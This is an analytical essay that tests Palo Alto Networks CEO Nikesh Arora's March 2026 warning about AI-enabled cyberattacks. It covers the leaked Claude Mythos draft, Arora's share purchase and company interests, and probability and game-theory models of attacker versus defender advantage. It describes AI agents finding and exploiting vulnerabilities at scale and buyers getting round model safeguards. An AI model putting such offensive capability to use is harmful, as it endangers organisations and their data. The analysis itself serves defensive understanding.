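# Nikesh Arora's March 2026 warning that new AI models would make cyberattacks easier

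## What Arora wrote on 30 March 2026

Nikesh Arora, chief executive of the American security company Palo Alto Networks, published a short essay called *Weaponized Intelligence* on the company's website on 30 March 2026. He warned that upcoming models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers would be good at finding weaknesses in software, that sophisticated attacks would keep getting easier to carry out over the following six months, and that one person would be able to run campaigns that once took a team. Most of the second half covers defence and what Arora wanted from security companies and AI developers.

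Arora has been chairman and chief executive of Palo Alto Networks since June 2018. His earlier posts include president of SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, and chief business officer of Google (World Economic Forum, *Nikesh Arora*). Nir Zuk, an Israeli entrepreneur, cofounded the company in 2005, and it began by selling firewalls, which filter the traffic between a network and the outside world (Garfinkle, 2026, *Palo Alto Networks' Nikesh Arora is building a defense*). Its products now also protect cloud computing, AI tools and the identity systems that decide who may log in to what, and it sells software that customers' security staff use to watch for attacks. In September Palo Alto Networks (2026) reported more than 70,000 customers and revenue of $11.48 billion for the year to 31 July, about four fifths of it from subscriptions and support. Revenue in the following quarter was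 $3.44 billion, 39% more than a year earlier. The company's threat research and incident response team, Unit 42, investigates break-ins for customers and publishes figures from those cases.

### The stages of an intrusion

For example, an attacker might want to steal the customer records that a wholesaler keeps in a database on its own network. The attacker looks for a weakness, finds one in a server that faces the internet, and uses it to get in. This initial access usually carries few rights, so the attacker next gains privileges by taking over an account that can open more of the network, ideally an administrator's. The attacker then reaches the database and copies it.

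The weakness in the server is a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. An *exploit* is the code or procedure that uses a vulnerability to gain access or cause harm. Developing an exploit for a known vulnerability can take considerable work. *Initial access* is the moment an attacker first gets into a victim's systems, and *exfiltration* is copying data out of them. Investigators often time an attack from initial access to exfiltration, which leaves out the search that came before.

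A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that attackers can use before a fix exists. An *n-day* is already public and usually has a patch, but it remains exploitable on unpatched machines. A *CVE* is an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. One entry may cover several flaws, so a count of CVEs only approximates the number of flaws.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. An *AI agent* is a model given tools so that it can take a series of actions towards a goal with little or no human direction. A developer that sells access to a model over the internet can refuse customers, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it has no such control over an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Researchers can safely measure how far a model or agent gets in an attack by using a *cyber range*, a simulated computer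 network built for testing attacks and defences.

### Six claims

Arora sometimes makes several claims in one paragraph. Some of his claims are forecasts, one is a pair of statistics, and the last is a recommendation.

1. Anthropic, OpenAI and others "will soon be releasing" models that are proficient at finding vulnerabilities at scale.
2. Over the next six months the barrier to sophisticated attacks "will continue to diminish", and a "hacker's dream weapon" will be available to anyone with a credit card and a computer.
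3. A single attacker "will now be able to run campaigns that once required entire teams".
4. The fastest AI-assisted attacks already go from access to exfiltration in 25 minutes, while the average enterprise takes days to detect an intrusion.
5. The contest is lopsided and, "for now", it favours the attacker.
6. The remedy is to use AI in defence, to consolidate security tools that now work separately, and for the AI developers to release their models responsibly.

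Arora attributed much of the danger to neglect. He wrote that the average company relies on thousands of technology vendors and millions of open-source components, and has accumulated years of configuration errors, overlooked connection points and access rules that nobody rechecked. "The vulnerabilities being targeted are not hard to find," he added. On this account, a model could be dangerous without discovering anything ingenious, as long as it could keep searching and was cheap enough to run in large numbers. He thought companies were also adding new weaknesses, because employees were trying out AI agents without understanding the exposure, and people with no training in software were producing it by "vibe coding", in which they describe what they want and an AI model writes the program. He included AI developers in his warning, as their data centres run on the same sort of enterprise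 IT as everyone else's.

### The press version

*Palo Alto CEO Nikesh Arora Warns OpenAI, Anthropic Models Could Boost Cyberattacks*, on the share-trading platform Webull, is a copy of a report by the financial news service Benzinga. It is mostly a fair summary, but it changed two of the claims in ways that matter to anyone checking them.

The first change was to the date. Benzinga wrote that the AI companies "could, within six months, roll out" models able to find vulnerabilities at scale. Arora said only that the releases would come "soon", and applied the six months to the falling barrier to cyberattacks. A single announcement in April would have settled a forecast about releases, but Arora's forecast depends on who can use a released model by the end of September, and for what.

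Benzinga also wrote that AI-powered attacks "could" go from breach to data theft in 25 minutes, where Arora had written that the fastest ones already did. The change made the claim harder to disprove, because it no longer described what attackers were already doing when he published it.

Arora wrote about how hard cyberattacks are to carry out and how many people they take. He did not forecast the number of attacks, although the headline warned that the models could boost cyberattacks within six months. Easier attacks would probably become more frequent eventually, so attack counts are indirect evidence about his argument. But the count could rise for reasons unrelated to AI, or stay flat for a while after attacks became easier.

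Thoelcke, in *Palo Alto's CEO Said 'AI Must Fight AI'*, another piece for investors, described Arora as arguing that AI was eroding the defender's advantage, but Arora wrote in the essay that the attacker currently has the advantage. Both articles discussed the essay alongside Arora's purchase of almost $10 million of the company's shares a few days earlier and an accidental data exposure at Anthropic on Friday 27 March. The leak revealed an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, and described it as a "step change" in capabilities. Arora did not name Mythos, but people reading the essay that Monday could have connected his word "soon" with that model.

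### What would show that the models are proficient

The claim about the models themselves is the best suited of the six to a controlled test. Researchers can give a model a body of software, let it search for flaws, and have people check each one it reports. The claim gains support if a large share of the reported flaws are real, if those flaws are serious, and if the search is cheap enough to repeat across thousands of programs. It loses support if experts have to steer the model at every step, or if false alarms far outnumber the real flaws. "At scale" matters as much as "proficient", because a model that finds one spectacular flaw after weeks of expert help would not meet Arora's description.

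He also wrote that the new models were "not incremental improvements". Running older models through the same test would check this claim. Palo Alto Networks' *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity*, published on 17 April, put the improvement of Mythos over Anthropic's previous leading model at roughly 50% in "coding efficiency". That figure measures writing code, so it is weak evidence about finding flaws, which could have improved by much more or much less.

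Arora thought the vulnerabilities in question were easy to find, so discovering zero-days in software that experts have examined for years is a harder test than his argument requires. A model that fails it might still be very good at the work he described, which was finding forgotten n-days and careless settings across a large company. In the April guide, his company went further than the essay and expected attackers to discover zero-days at scale, generate exploits "in near real time" and build autonomous attack agents.

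### The six-month window

Arora's prediction that the barrier would "continue to diminish" could hardly turn out false. He assumed that the barrier was already falling on 30 March, and any further fall, however slight, would make the prediction true. He also did not say what the barrier consists of, which might be skill, money, time or the number of people an attack needs. To prove him wrong, someone would have to show that by the end of September sophisticated attacks had become no easier in any of these respects, perhaps because developers had withheld their new models, or because companies had fixed old vulnerabilities faster than attackers could find them.

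The sentence about the credit card is different because it describes terms of sale, which are on record for any given day. It has no date of its own, but it comes directly after the sentence about the next six months, and most readers will have taken that period to cover both. The *six-month window* therefore runs from 30 March to 30 September 2026, and its last day is the one on which to check whether the weapon was available to anyone.

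The forecast also depends on what counts as the weapon. The fairest standard is the class of model the essay was about, which Arora expected developers to release soon. The forecast was right if, on 30 September, an ordinary buyer with no vetting and no standing as a security professional could pay for a model of that class and use it in an attack. It was wrong if such models were still restricted to approved organisations. Some cases fall in between. If a developer sold a strong model to the public with safeguards that block requests for help with attacks, the answer would depend on how easily buyers got round them. If the public had access to models somewhat weaker than the restricted ones, it would depend on how much the difference mattered to an attacker. An open-weight model of equal strength would satisfy the forecast more thoroughly than one sold commercially, since no one could withdraw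 it.

In the essay's passage on defence, Arora wrote, "Attackers have access to this technology, and so do we." He may have meant AI models in general. If he meant the new models, he was saying that attackers already had them, which would leave no reason for a six-month countdown.

Over the following weeks, the company restated its forecast several times, and the event it predicted changed. In its April guide, it predicted that models with deep cybersecurity capabilities would "become commonplace" within six months. This is easier to check than a falling barrier, because one can count the models and see who makes them. A month later, Palo Alto Networks' *A New Era of Security* (2026) described the earlier forecast as a six-month window "before attackers gained access" and added that the timeline had "accelerated significantly". Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities*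 (2026) gave the revised estimate as three to five months from 13 May before attackers broadly gained access to such capabilities.

Attackers would have gained access if a single criminal group had a stolen login. They would have gained it broadly only if many groups had it, and the models would be commonplace only if several developers offered them. The dates also differ slightly. Three to five months from 13 May runs from mid-August to mid-October, so the supposedly faster timetable ends about two weeks after Arora's original window closed. Six months from the April guide ends on 17 October, which would make the May estimate faster, but by only four days at its far end.

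### One attacker, and 25 minutes

Arora's claim that one person can now run a campaign that once took a team is about what is possible, so a single well-documented case would be enough to establish it. The case would need to show that one person was behind a campaign against many victims, and that AI did work for which that person would otherwise have needed colleagues. Both points are hard to prove. Investigators often cannot tell how many people are behind an attack, and an attacker who seems to work alone may have bought stolen passwords and finished tools from other criminals, which would make the campaign the work of several people. Some individuals also broke into large organisations long before AI could help them, so the case would have to involve more targets or more difficult work than one person could manage before.

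An absence of such cases would be weaker evidence, because people may be able to do something and not do it, or do it undetected. Tests on a cyber range help to provide the missing evidence. An agent that completes every stage of an intrusion on its own shows that the human labour can be replaced, at least on a network that nobody is seriously defending.

The statement about speed combines two numbers that need separate evidence. The 25 minutes matches a figure that came from simulated attacks, as SecureWorld's *The Machine-Speed Mandate* makes clear. Timed records of real intrusions in which the attackers used AI would be better evidence. The claim that enterprises take days to notice can be checked against a good independent source. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, measures dwell time, the period between an attacker's arrival and detection. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026*,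 which draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations during 2025, gives a global median of 14 days, up from 11. Arora's "days" was, if anything, an understatement. However, Mandiant's cases are break-ins serious enough to investigate, so they may not represent the average enterprise.

The comparison is a little unfair because it sets the fastest attacks against the average defender. Mandiant saw attackers diverge in 2025, with some criminal groups seeking immediate impact while espionage groups tried to stay hidden for as long as possible. A median across all of them includes many intrusions meant to go unnoticed, so it gives little idea of how long victims take to notice a fast theft. Still, Arora's broader point does not depend on the exact number of minutes, because if detection takes days, the data is gone whether the theft took 25 minutes or several hours. The precise figure matters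 most to well-run companies that can respond within an hour or so.

### An advantage "for now", and the remedy

Arora wrote that attackers have the upper hand "for now", giving the familiar reason that they need to succeed only once while defenders have to succeed every time. He did not say how long "for now" would last, so the claim is hard to disprove whether or not defenders later pull ahead. A useful test is to compare how soon attackers start to use a vulnerability after it becomes public with how soon companies install the patch. Arora was right about the present if the gap widens in the attackers' favour as models improve, while a closing gap would mean that the period he had in mind is ending.

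He said it would end because defenders can run the same models on their own systems to find, confirm and patch vulnerabilities "essentially in real-time". This is one of the essay's more demanding claims, because even when a flaw is found quickly, somebody has to write the patch, test it and install it on every machine without breaking the systems that depend on it. N-days stay exploitable for a long time, which is a reason to doubt that better searching will be enough.

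The models would also need what Arora called scaffolding. By this he meant sensors across a company's network, cloud services, computers and browsers, a single store for the data they collect, and fewer separate tools. He wrote that AI models are not effective as comprehensive defence systems and "never will be". To support consolidation, he cited research in which 75% of breaches had left traces in the victim's logs that should have raised an alarm, but nobody acted on them in time. The statistic is good evidence that companies miss signals. It does not establish that buying more of their security from one supplier would fix the problem, a conclusion that would benefit Arora's company, which sells a broad range of security products. Better evidence would be a finding that companies with consolidated tools detected intrusions sooner, or lost less, than similar companies with scattered tools.

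Arora asked AI developers to release models responsibly, after consulting defenders and what he called the "national guardians of security". He also wanted defenders to get the new capabilities swiftly. Developers could meet both requests by releasing a model in stages, starting with defenders. But if that worked, it would keep the capabilities from anyone who had only a credit card and a computer, and his own forecast would fail. If the forecast had not come true by 30 September, that could mean that Arora had overestimated the danger or that the developers had done what he asked. The answer would depend on whether the models were too weak to be worth restricting or strong enough that someone decided to hold them back.

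## Where the warning came from and who stood to gain

Arora knew a lot about how intruders get into companies because his staff investigate break-ins. But much of his essay was about unreleased AI models, and he did not say that he or anyone at Palo Alto Networks had tried one. He also had a financial interest in the remedy. His account is good evidence about forgotten servers and careless settings, but weaker evidence about what the new models could do or who would soon be able to buy them.

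### From the leak to the essay

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported in Fortune at 10:27 pm Eastern time on Thursday 26 March that Anthropic had left a draft blog post about Claude Mythos in a data store that anyone could search. Anthropic had closed the store that day after the magazine alerted it. Some accounts date the leak to Friday 27 March, but that was when the stock market reacted.

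The draft had headings and a publication date, which suggested a planned product launch. In it, Anthropic called Mythos "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and expected later models to exploit vulnerabilities much faster than defenders could respond. It said Mythos was expensive to run and not ready for general release, and that organisations would get early access so they could strengthen their code first. Anthropic confirmed to Fortune that a small group of customers was already testing the model.

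Nolan explained in a companion report, *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (2026), that Anthropic's publishing system made every uploaded file public unless someone changed the setting. This had left close to 3,000 unpublished files publicly accessible. Anthropic blamed human error and said its AI tools had played no part. Four days later, Arora listed configuration errors among the weaknesses that the new models would be very good at finding.

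Security shares fell on Friday 27 March. *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble* (Kumaresan, 2026) reported that Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, a competitor, were both down 5% by late morning. Thoelcke dated Palo Alto's fall to 28 March, which was a Saturday. Fortune (2026) later reported losses of between 5% and 11% across seven security companies, and attributed them to a fear that capable AI models would reduce demand for traditional security products. Investors had the same worry in February, when Anthropic launched a product called Claude Code Security. Arora bought almost $10 million of his company's shares on 27 March. Axios published a column about the coming models on Sunday 29 March, and Arora's essay appeared on Monday.

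### The wording shared with Axios

The Axios column *Behind the Curtain* relied on the leaked draft and on unnamed "top AI and government officials" who had spoken to Jim VandeHei, Axios' chief executive. According to the column, Anthropic was privately warning senior government officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026. One source briefed on the coming models said such an attack could happen within the year.

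Several phrases in the column closely match phrases in the essay that Palo Alto Networks published the next day.

| Axios, 29 March | Arora, 30 March |
|---|---|
| "Anthropic, OpenAI and other tech giants will soon release new models" | "Anthropic, OpenAI and others will soon be releasing models" |
| "The threat is no longer theoretical" | "The frontier model capabilities are no longer theoretical" |
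| "It's a hacker's dream weapon" | "A hacker's dream weapon will be available" |
| A single person can run "campaigns that once required entire teams" | A single bad actor will be able to run "campaigns that once required entire teams" |
| "employees testing agents without realizing" | "Employees are testing agents without fully understanding" |
| "without rest or pause" | "do not pause for sleep" |

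The column appeared before Arora's essay, which does not cite it. The match does not show how the wording got into the essay. Arora or someone helping him could have read the column, or both texts could have drawn on the same conversations.

Either way, the overlap affects how much evidence the two warnings provide together. Suppose a reader thinks the danger is as likely to be real as not, and that an informed person is three times as likely to give a warning if it is real. One warning moves the odds to three to one. A second warning from someone who reached the same view independently would move them to nine to one. If the second person is only repeating the first, the odds stay at three to one, because the repetition would have come whether or not the danger was real. Arora had knowledge of his own, so his essay was more than a repetition, but it added little to what Axios had printed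 about the power of the coming models.

Axios's sources also overlapped, because Anthropic had written the draft and was also briefing government officials. Some of those officials may have seen tests themselves, but any who were repeating what Anthropic had told them were not independent sources. Much of the alarm that weekend therefore came from one company's assessment of its own model. Anthropic was better placed than anyone to make that assessment, but it was also preparing to sell the model. The same caution applies to later government warnings wherever officials relied on what the developers had told them.

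Two parts of Arora's forecast do not appear in the column: the six-month period and the buyer with a credit card and a computer. The leaked draft gave little support for either. In it, Anthropic described an expensive model that it would release cautiously, starting with defenders, so a reader would have expected ordinary buyers to wait. Anthropic's prediction of a coming wave of similar models gives Arora some support, since another developer might be less careful. But he gave no evidence for the timing, the part of the essay for which he is most clearly responsible.

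### Whether Palo Alto had tried the models

Palo Alto Networks wrote in its May update to the *Defender's Guide* that it began testing Mythos on 7 April, eight days after the essay. It tested the model as a launch partner in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme to give selected organisations early access so they could secure important software. Anthropic (2026) announced the programme the same day and named eleven outside partners, including Palo Alto Networks, Microsoft, Google and CrowdStrike.

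The company could have been one of the customers already testing Mythos in March, whom neither Nolan nor Anthropic named. The date the company gives for its own access counts against this, and nothing public contradicts that date. It probably still knew something about the model, because eleven organisations are unlikely to have joined such a programme on the morning it was announced, and Arora wrote in the essay that his company's work with the AI labs was "well underway". He may have heard a good deal from Anthropic by then, but that would still be Anthropic's account of its own model.

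In the April guide, Palo Alto Networks reported testing OpenAI's latest models through Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's programme for approved security users. It did not say when the testing began, so some of it could have come before the essay.

Arora could also have seen where the technology was heading without special access. In February OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as highly capable at cybersecurity tasks, and Anthropic had released Opus 4.6, which could find previously unknown vulnerabilities in software already in use. Anyone who tried those models could reasonably have expected their successors to be good at finding vulnerabilities. Such tests would have been a better basis for the essay than a leaked draft, but Arora did not cite a test of any model.

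In the May update, the company said the big question a few weeks earlier had been whether it was overstating what the models could do. After more testing, it was confident that it had not overstated this, and thought the models were "likely even better" at finding vulnerabilities than it had first reported. Because this is a first-hand account, it deserves more weight than the March essay on the same point, although it came from the same company, which stood to gain.

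### The money

Palo Alto Networks' *Statement of Changes in Beneficial Ownership*, the form on which company insiders disclose their trades to the American securities regulator, shows that Arora bought 68,085 shares on 27 March. He paid an average of about $146.87 each, or just under $10 million in total. It was his first open-market purchase since November 2019, according to South (2026), in *Palo Alto Networks CEO Drops $10M on His Own Stock*.

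The purchase increased Arora's direct holding by about a quarter, to 343,394 shares. But a partnership and a trust that he managed held another 758,552, so the purchase added less than 7% to the total. He already had an interest in about $152 million of Palo Alto stock before that Friday's purchase, so he would have benefited from a rise in the price even without it.

On Monday the shares closed at $154.35, up 4.99%. Yahoo Finance's *Palo Alto (PANW) Jumps 5% as CEO Hikes Stake* attributed the rise to investors following Arora's example. The essay came out the same day, so its effect on the price is impossible to separate from that of the purchase or of an ordinary recovery after Friday's fall.

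The essay addressed a commercial problem that the fall had raised. If a general AI model could find and fix a company's vulnerabilities, the company might buy less from specialists like Palo Alto Networks. Arora argued that AI could never be a complete defence, so companies would still need the scaffolding he described, which his company sells. He could well be right about the limits of AI models, but that claim was also the reassurance his shareholders wanted that weekend.

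By May the company was selling a service for this threat called Frontier AI Defense. Its first element, which Palo Alto Networks called "Advanced Access", used early access to frontier models to strengthen defences and simulate attacks before the same methods became common. This gave the company another interest, because its early access became more valuable as people came to see the restricted models as more dangerous. In the post introducing the service, the company warned customers that the window to prepare was closing and directed them to the product page. In August it announced a deal with OpenAI, and the announcement included the line "The window is still closing" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

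More than 1,200 customers contacted Palo Alto Networks after Mythos appeared, leading to 800 meetings in six weeks, according to Benzinga. In the company's June results, Arora said that advances in frontier AI had "increased the level of urgency around cybersecurity" (Palo Alto Networks, 2026). In August the company launched another programme, which uses advanced models to assess customers' systems, find vulnerabilities and help with upgrades. By September it had discussed this programme with at least 2,000 companies, Mint reported.

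That month Arora told investors that the world had about $1 trillion of "cybersecurity debt". He meant ageing security systems that companies would have to replace because the systems could not keep up with the speed of attacks. That is about 87 times his company's revenue for the year to July. Mint quoted the figure without explaining how he arrived at it, so it is closer to an estimate of possible sales than a measure of danger. Some old equipment may be worth replacing for reasons unrelated to AI, and some may be adequate if its owners install patches and correct the settings.

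Mint also reported that Palo Alto's shares had risen 113% from 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. Benzinga gave the same percentage for April to June, so either the price was about the same at the end of the summer as at the start, or one of the reports has the wrong dates. Either way, the shares more than doubled over the year. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Palo Alto Networks turns $10,000 into $521,637 since its 2012 IPO* (2026), the $10,000 investment in its title was worth less than $200,000 in early 2026. If Arora kept all his shares, a 113% rise would be worth roughly $11 million on those he bought in March and about $170 million on those in which he already had an interest.

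Given the timing, his essay probably caused little of this rise. On 7 April Palo Alto's shares gained nearly 5% and CrowdStrike's 6.2%, according to Webull's *Anthropic Locks Down Claude Mythos Over Hack Risk*, after Anthropic named both companies as partners. CrowdStrike went on to gain 95% between April and June. Investors had changed their minds about the whole industry, and Arora considered the launch of Mythos a turning point. He said in September that he had spent eight years telling customers they were unprepared, and that Anthropic had made the risks clear in a single event. The rise is also poor evidence that he was right about attacks, because security companies can sell more whether attacks have become easier or customers only fear that they will.

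### Reasons to take him seriously

Arora could still be right despite his financial interest. Palo Alto Networks makes money by protecting customers from cyberattacks, so its staff see many of them. Ignoring everyone who sells security would mean ignoring most of the people who investigate intrusions. It makes more sense to discount the claims Arora would have had reason to make whether or not they were true, and to look for evidence on his other claims from people with less to gain.

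Some analysts outside the company had already reached a similar view. Kumaresan reported on the Friday that the investment bank Stephens thought models like Mythos might increase cyber threats rather than reduce the need for security. An analyst at Bernstein, another financial firm, argued that Anthropic was not entering the security software market. Neither firm had Arora's stake in the company, but both were commenting on demand for its products. Their comments provide little evidence about whether a single attacker could do a team's work by September.

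Arora's share purchase is evidence that he was sincere, at least about his company's prospects. He risked almost $10 million of his own money on a day when other investors were selling. The company also spent $1 billion on its own stock in the quarter to the end of April, at an average of $147.69 a share, according to MarketBeat's *Palo Alto Networks Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*. But the shares could recover even if his forecast was wrong and sophisticated attacks became no easier, either because customers were frightened or because investors decided that Anthropic was no threat to the company.

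His earlier statements are better evidence that he did not invent the warning in response to the leak. On 30 March 2025, exactly a year before the essay, SiliconANGLE (2025) published an analysis of a Palo Alto Networks conference in New York. It argued that only AI could fight AI, and reported the company's view that customers should combine their security tools on a single platform. In December, Axios' *Palo Alto Networks CEO says AI demands a new focus* (2025) reported that Arora had already made the essay's point that attackers "have to be right once" and defenders every time. He recommended that companies spend their money on detecting and repairing damage instead of trying to protect everything.

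This consistency suggests he is sincere, but it also weakens the link between the new models and his remedy. His company was already arguing for consolidated tools a year earlier, when the leading models were much weaker, so he could hardly have reached that position by studying Mythos.

His company had also been more optimistic a few months before. In November, Palo Alto Networks (2025) forecast that 2026 would be the "Year of the Defender", in which autonomous AI defence would be the only way to combat several new kinds of attack. By the end of March, Arora was writing that the attacker had the advantage "for now". Both positions could hold if he expected defenders to recover later in 2026. If he had changed his mind, it was probably because of what he had heard about the new models, since his views on the imbalance and the remedy had stayed much the same.

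## Whether attackers have the advantage: the argument

Arora argued that attackers have the advantage because they "only have to be right once". That maxim is older than the models he was warning about, and Goldstein, in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, attributes it to security professionals in general. The advantage is real, but its size depends on what each attempt requires of the attacker and what the defender can do about it in time.

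### One success in many attempts

Suppose each attempt to break into a company succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, so one failure does not change the odds of the next attempt. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. Even if p is only 1%, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

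AI agents matter here mainly because they make n larger. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical account of the model, describes a thousand runs that searched OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for a total cost of under $20,000, or less than $20 a run. Those runs examined source code on Anthropic's own machines, where no defender could notice a failure. Attempts on a live network are riskier, but *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that agents need not be expert hackers to be effective. Running many at once makes it worthwhile to attack obscure systems that used to require too much manual effort.

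A defender facing 3,000 attempts instead of 300 has to cut p, the chance that each attempt succeeds, from 1% to 0.1% to keep the same overall risk. That assumes the attempts are independent, which is doubtful when they all come from copies of one model. Suppose one company in 20 has a flaw that the model can exploit with a 20% chance on each attempt, and the other 19 are immune. The average success rate is still 1%, but 300 attempts on a company picked at random now succeed only about 5% of the time, because they will almost certainly breach a company with the flaw but can't breach the others. Carlini and colleagues had a similar problem in their own searches, so they told each agent to concentrate on a different file to avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times.

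Correlation protects a particular company much better than companies in general. An attacker who does not care which company they rob can make one attempt on each of 300 companies, which brings the chance of at least one success back to 95%. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025), a review that collected nine arguments for each side, lists the freedom to choose a victim among the attacker's advantages.

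### One alarm in many steps

An intruder also has to succeed at several steps. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin studied attacks on their employer, the American defence company Lockheed Martin. In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, they divided an intrusion into seven phases, from choosing a target to the final theft or sabotage. They called the sequence a *kill chain* because stopping the intruder at any phase breaks it. They concluded that even well-resourced attackers have "no inherent advantage over defenders".

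If an intrusion takes ten steps and the defender has a 20% chance of noticing each one, the chance that the intruder goes unnoticed is 0.8^10, or about 11%. A defender who misses four out of five steps will therefore still notice almost nine in ten intrusions.

This is compatible with Arora's maxim, because the intruder can try again. If each attempt has an 11% chance of going unnoticed, 27 independent attempts give a 95% chance that at least one will. But about 24 of the 27 would raise an alarm, and the defender can learn from those. Hutchins and colleagues pointed out that attackers reuse tools and servers to save money, so even a new zero-day gains them little if the defender recognises everything else they do. Cheap agents could weaken this defence by writing new tools for every attempt. But Lohn also expects more attempts to give defenders more chances to trace an attacker and disrupt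 the equipment behind the attacks.

The defender's calculation also assumes that the chances of detecting each step are independent. If all the alarms rely on the same sensor and it does not cover the machine the intruder is using, the intruder can complete all ten steps unseen. In the extreme case, where the defender notices either every step or none, 80% of intrusions go undetected. Some attacks also need very few steps. Lohn cites Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read other people's private information directly from web servers.

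### Noticing in time

An alarm is useful only if somebody can act on it before the data is stolen. Suppose the ten steps take equal time, an alarm can sound at the end of each one, and the company needs two hours to respond.

| Length of the attack | Steps at which an alarm comes in time | Chance that the theft succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | The first 8 | 17% |
| 4 hours | The first 5 | 33% |
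| 2.5 hours | The first 2 | 64% |
| 2 hours or less | None | 100% |

The defender is equally good at noticing intruders in every row, so speed alone explains why the defender goes from usually winning to always losing. The fastest quarter of the attackers that Palo Alto Networks studied in 2025 took just over an hour to steal data, according to Hindustan Times' *The war between businesses and hackers enters a perilous new phase*. A two-hour response would have been too late to stop any of them.

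Companies can slow an intruder down. Lohn suggests holding large file transfers and other suspicious actions until a person approves them, much as a website locks an account after too many wrong passwords. This reduces productivity somewhat. Companies can also let software respond automatically, but a program that can disconnect machines may stop legitimate work by mistake, and an attacker may be able to trigger this deliberately.

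### The same model on both sides

A defender with a capable model can search its own code for vulnerabilities before releasing it, with full access and as much computing power as it can afford. An intruder inside a company's network has neither advantage, and Lohn points out that sending a gigabyte of the victim's software elsewhere for analysis would risk detection. Open-source code is the exception, because anyone can download and search it at leisure, and most companies depend on a great deal of it.

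Patching a flaw takes longer than finding it, and defenders cannot skip testing without risking a failure like the faulty CrowdStrike update that grounded airlines in 2024. Attackers can tolerate much less reliable work, because an exploit that fails half the time may still succeed on the next attempt.

Publishing the patch also helps attackers, since the change to the code shows them where the flaw was. Until users install the patch, they are therefore at greater risk. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), which applies game theory to the release of AI models, cites work from 2008 on generating exploits from patches automatically. Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos could do this without human help, and much faster than the days or weeks a skilled researcher had usually needed.

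Many companies are in the second group. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a British government finding that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Software makers can be slow too. When Anthropic announced Mythos, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched, partly because Anthropic had people check the most serious findings before reporting them.

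*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that the important question is whether AI produces findings and patches faster than organisations can assess and ship them. AI could also speed up that work. Lohn thinks defenders may have more to gain from speed, especially in installing patches widely, than attackers, who are already fast.

### What happens when both sides improve

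Scholars borrow the term *offence-defence balance* from military studies to describe the relative cost or difficulty of attacking and defending. In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), Slayton rejected the idea that cyberspace has a single balance. She accepted that complex software favours attackers, because defenders are unlikely to find all of its many flaws first. But she attributed most of the apparent advantage to poor management by defenders and to attackers' simpler goals. Physical sabotage is harder than theft. By her estimate, Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on Iran's nuclear enrichment, probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, and it delayed the programme by less than three months.

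Slayton's argument fits Arora's description of old, neglected weaknesses. If bad management is the cause, companies can address it without waiting for better technology.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, modelled what happens when both sides get better at finding flaws. In their model, better tools help attackers at first and defenders later. If a system contains N flaws, of which the attacker finds A at random and the defender finds and fixes D, the attacker ends up with, on average, A × (N − D)/N zero-days. With 100 flaws, the attacker gets 9 zero-days if both sides find 10 flaws, 25 if both find 50, 9 if both find 90, and none once the defender has found them all.

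The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If attackers and defenders use similar AI models, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which favours the defender, because a flaw the defender has fixed is useless to the attacker. The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime, which is unlikely when companies are using AI to write more software.

The model's assumption that every flaw found is also fixed matters even more. If companies install only half of the fixes, the attacker in the example with 100 flaws would have 9.5 usable flaws when both sides find 10, 37.5 when both find 50, and 50 when both find all of them, so the number never turns in the defender's favour. Some of these flaws would be n-days by then, but they would still let an attacker in.

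Murphy and Stone describe a similar situation. Their "trailing-edge organizations" run old software, have few security staff and install patches slowly. Many have avoided harm because there were too few skilled attackers to target them all. Murphy and Stone expect AI to remove that protection by making attacks cheaper, even if the best-defended companies become safer.

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (October 2026) compares the net growth rate of attackers with the rates at which defenders discover and patch vulnerabilities. In its baseline case, attackers grow at 0.15, while defenders discover at 0.25 and patch at 0.20, and the expected total number of exploits is 34. Doubling the capability of both sides raises attacker growth to 0.55, discovery to 0.50 and patching to 1.20. Patching is then easily fast enough, but discovery is slower than attacker growth, so the expected number of exploits has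 no limit. Equal improvement can therefore favour the attacker, and the defender's bottleneck may be discovery rather than patching.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) is more encouraging. In this model, an attacker stops searching altogether once the defender's discovery rate multiplied by its repair rate reaches a threshold. The threshold rises with the target's value and falls as searching gets more expensive. If AI makes searching ten times cheaper, the threshold rises tenfold. The defender can meet it by becoming ten times faster at either discovery or repair, or about 3.2 times faster at both. The result depends on the attacker caring about cost, so it fits a criminal looking for easy money better than a government determined to get into one particular network.

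### How long an advantage might last

People who disagree about whether attackers have the advantage are sometimes measuring it at different scales. Lawfare's *Understanding the Offense’s Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* distinguishes five, from one system facing one threat to cyberspace as a whole. For example, a well-run bank could become safer while the average company became easier to attack.

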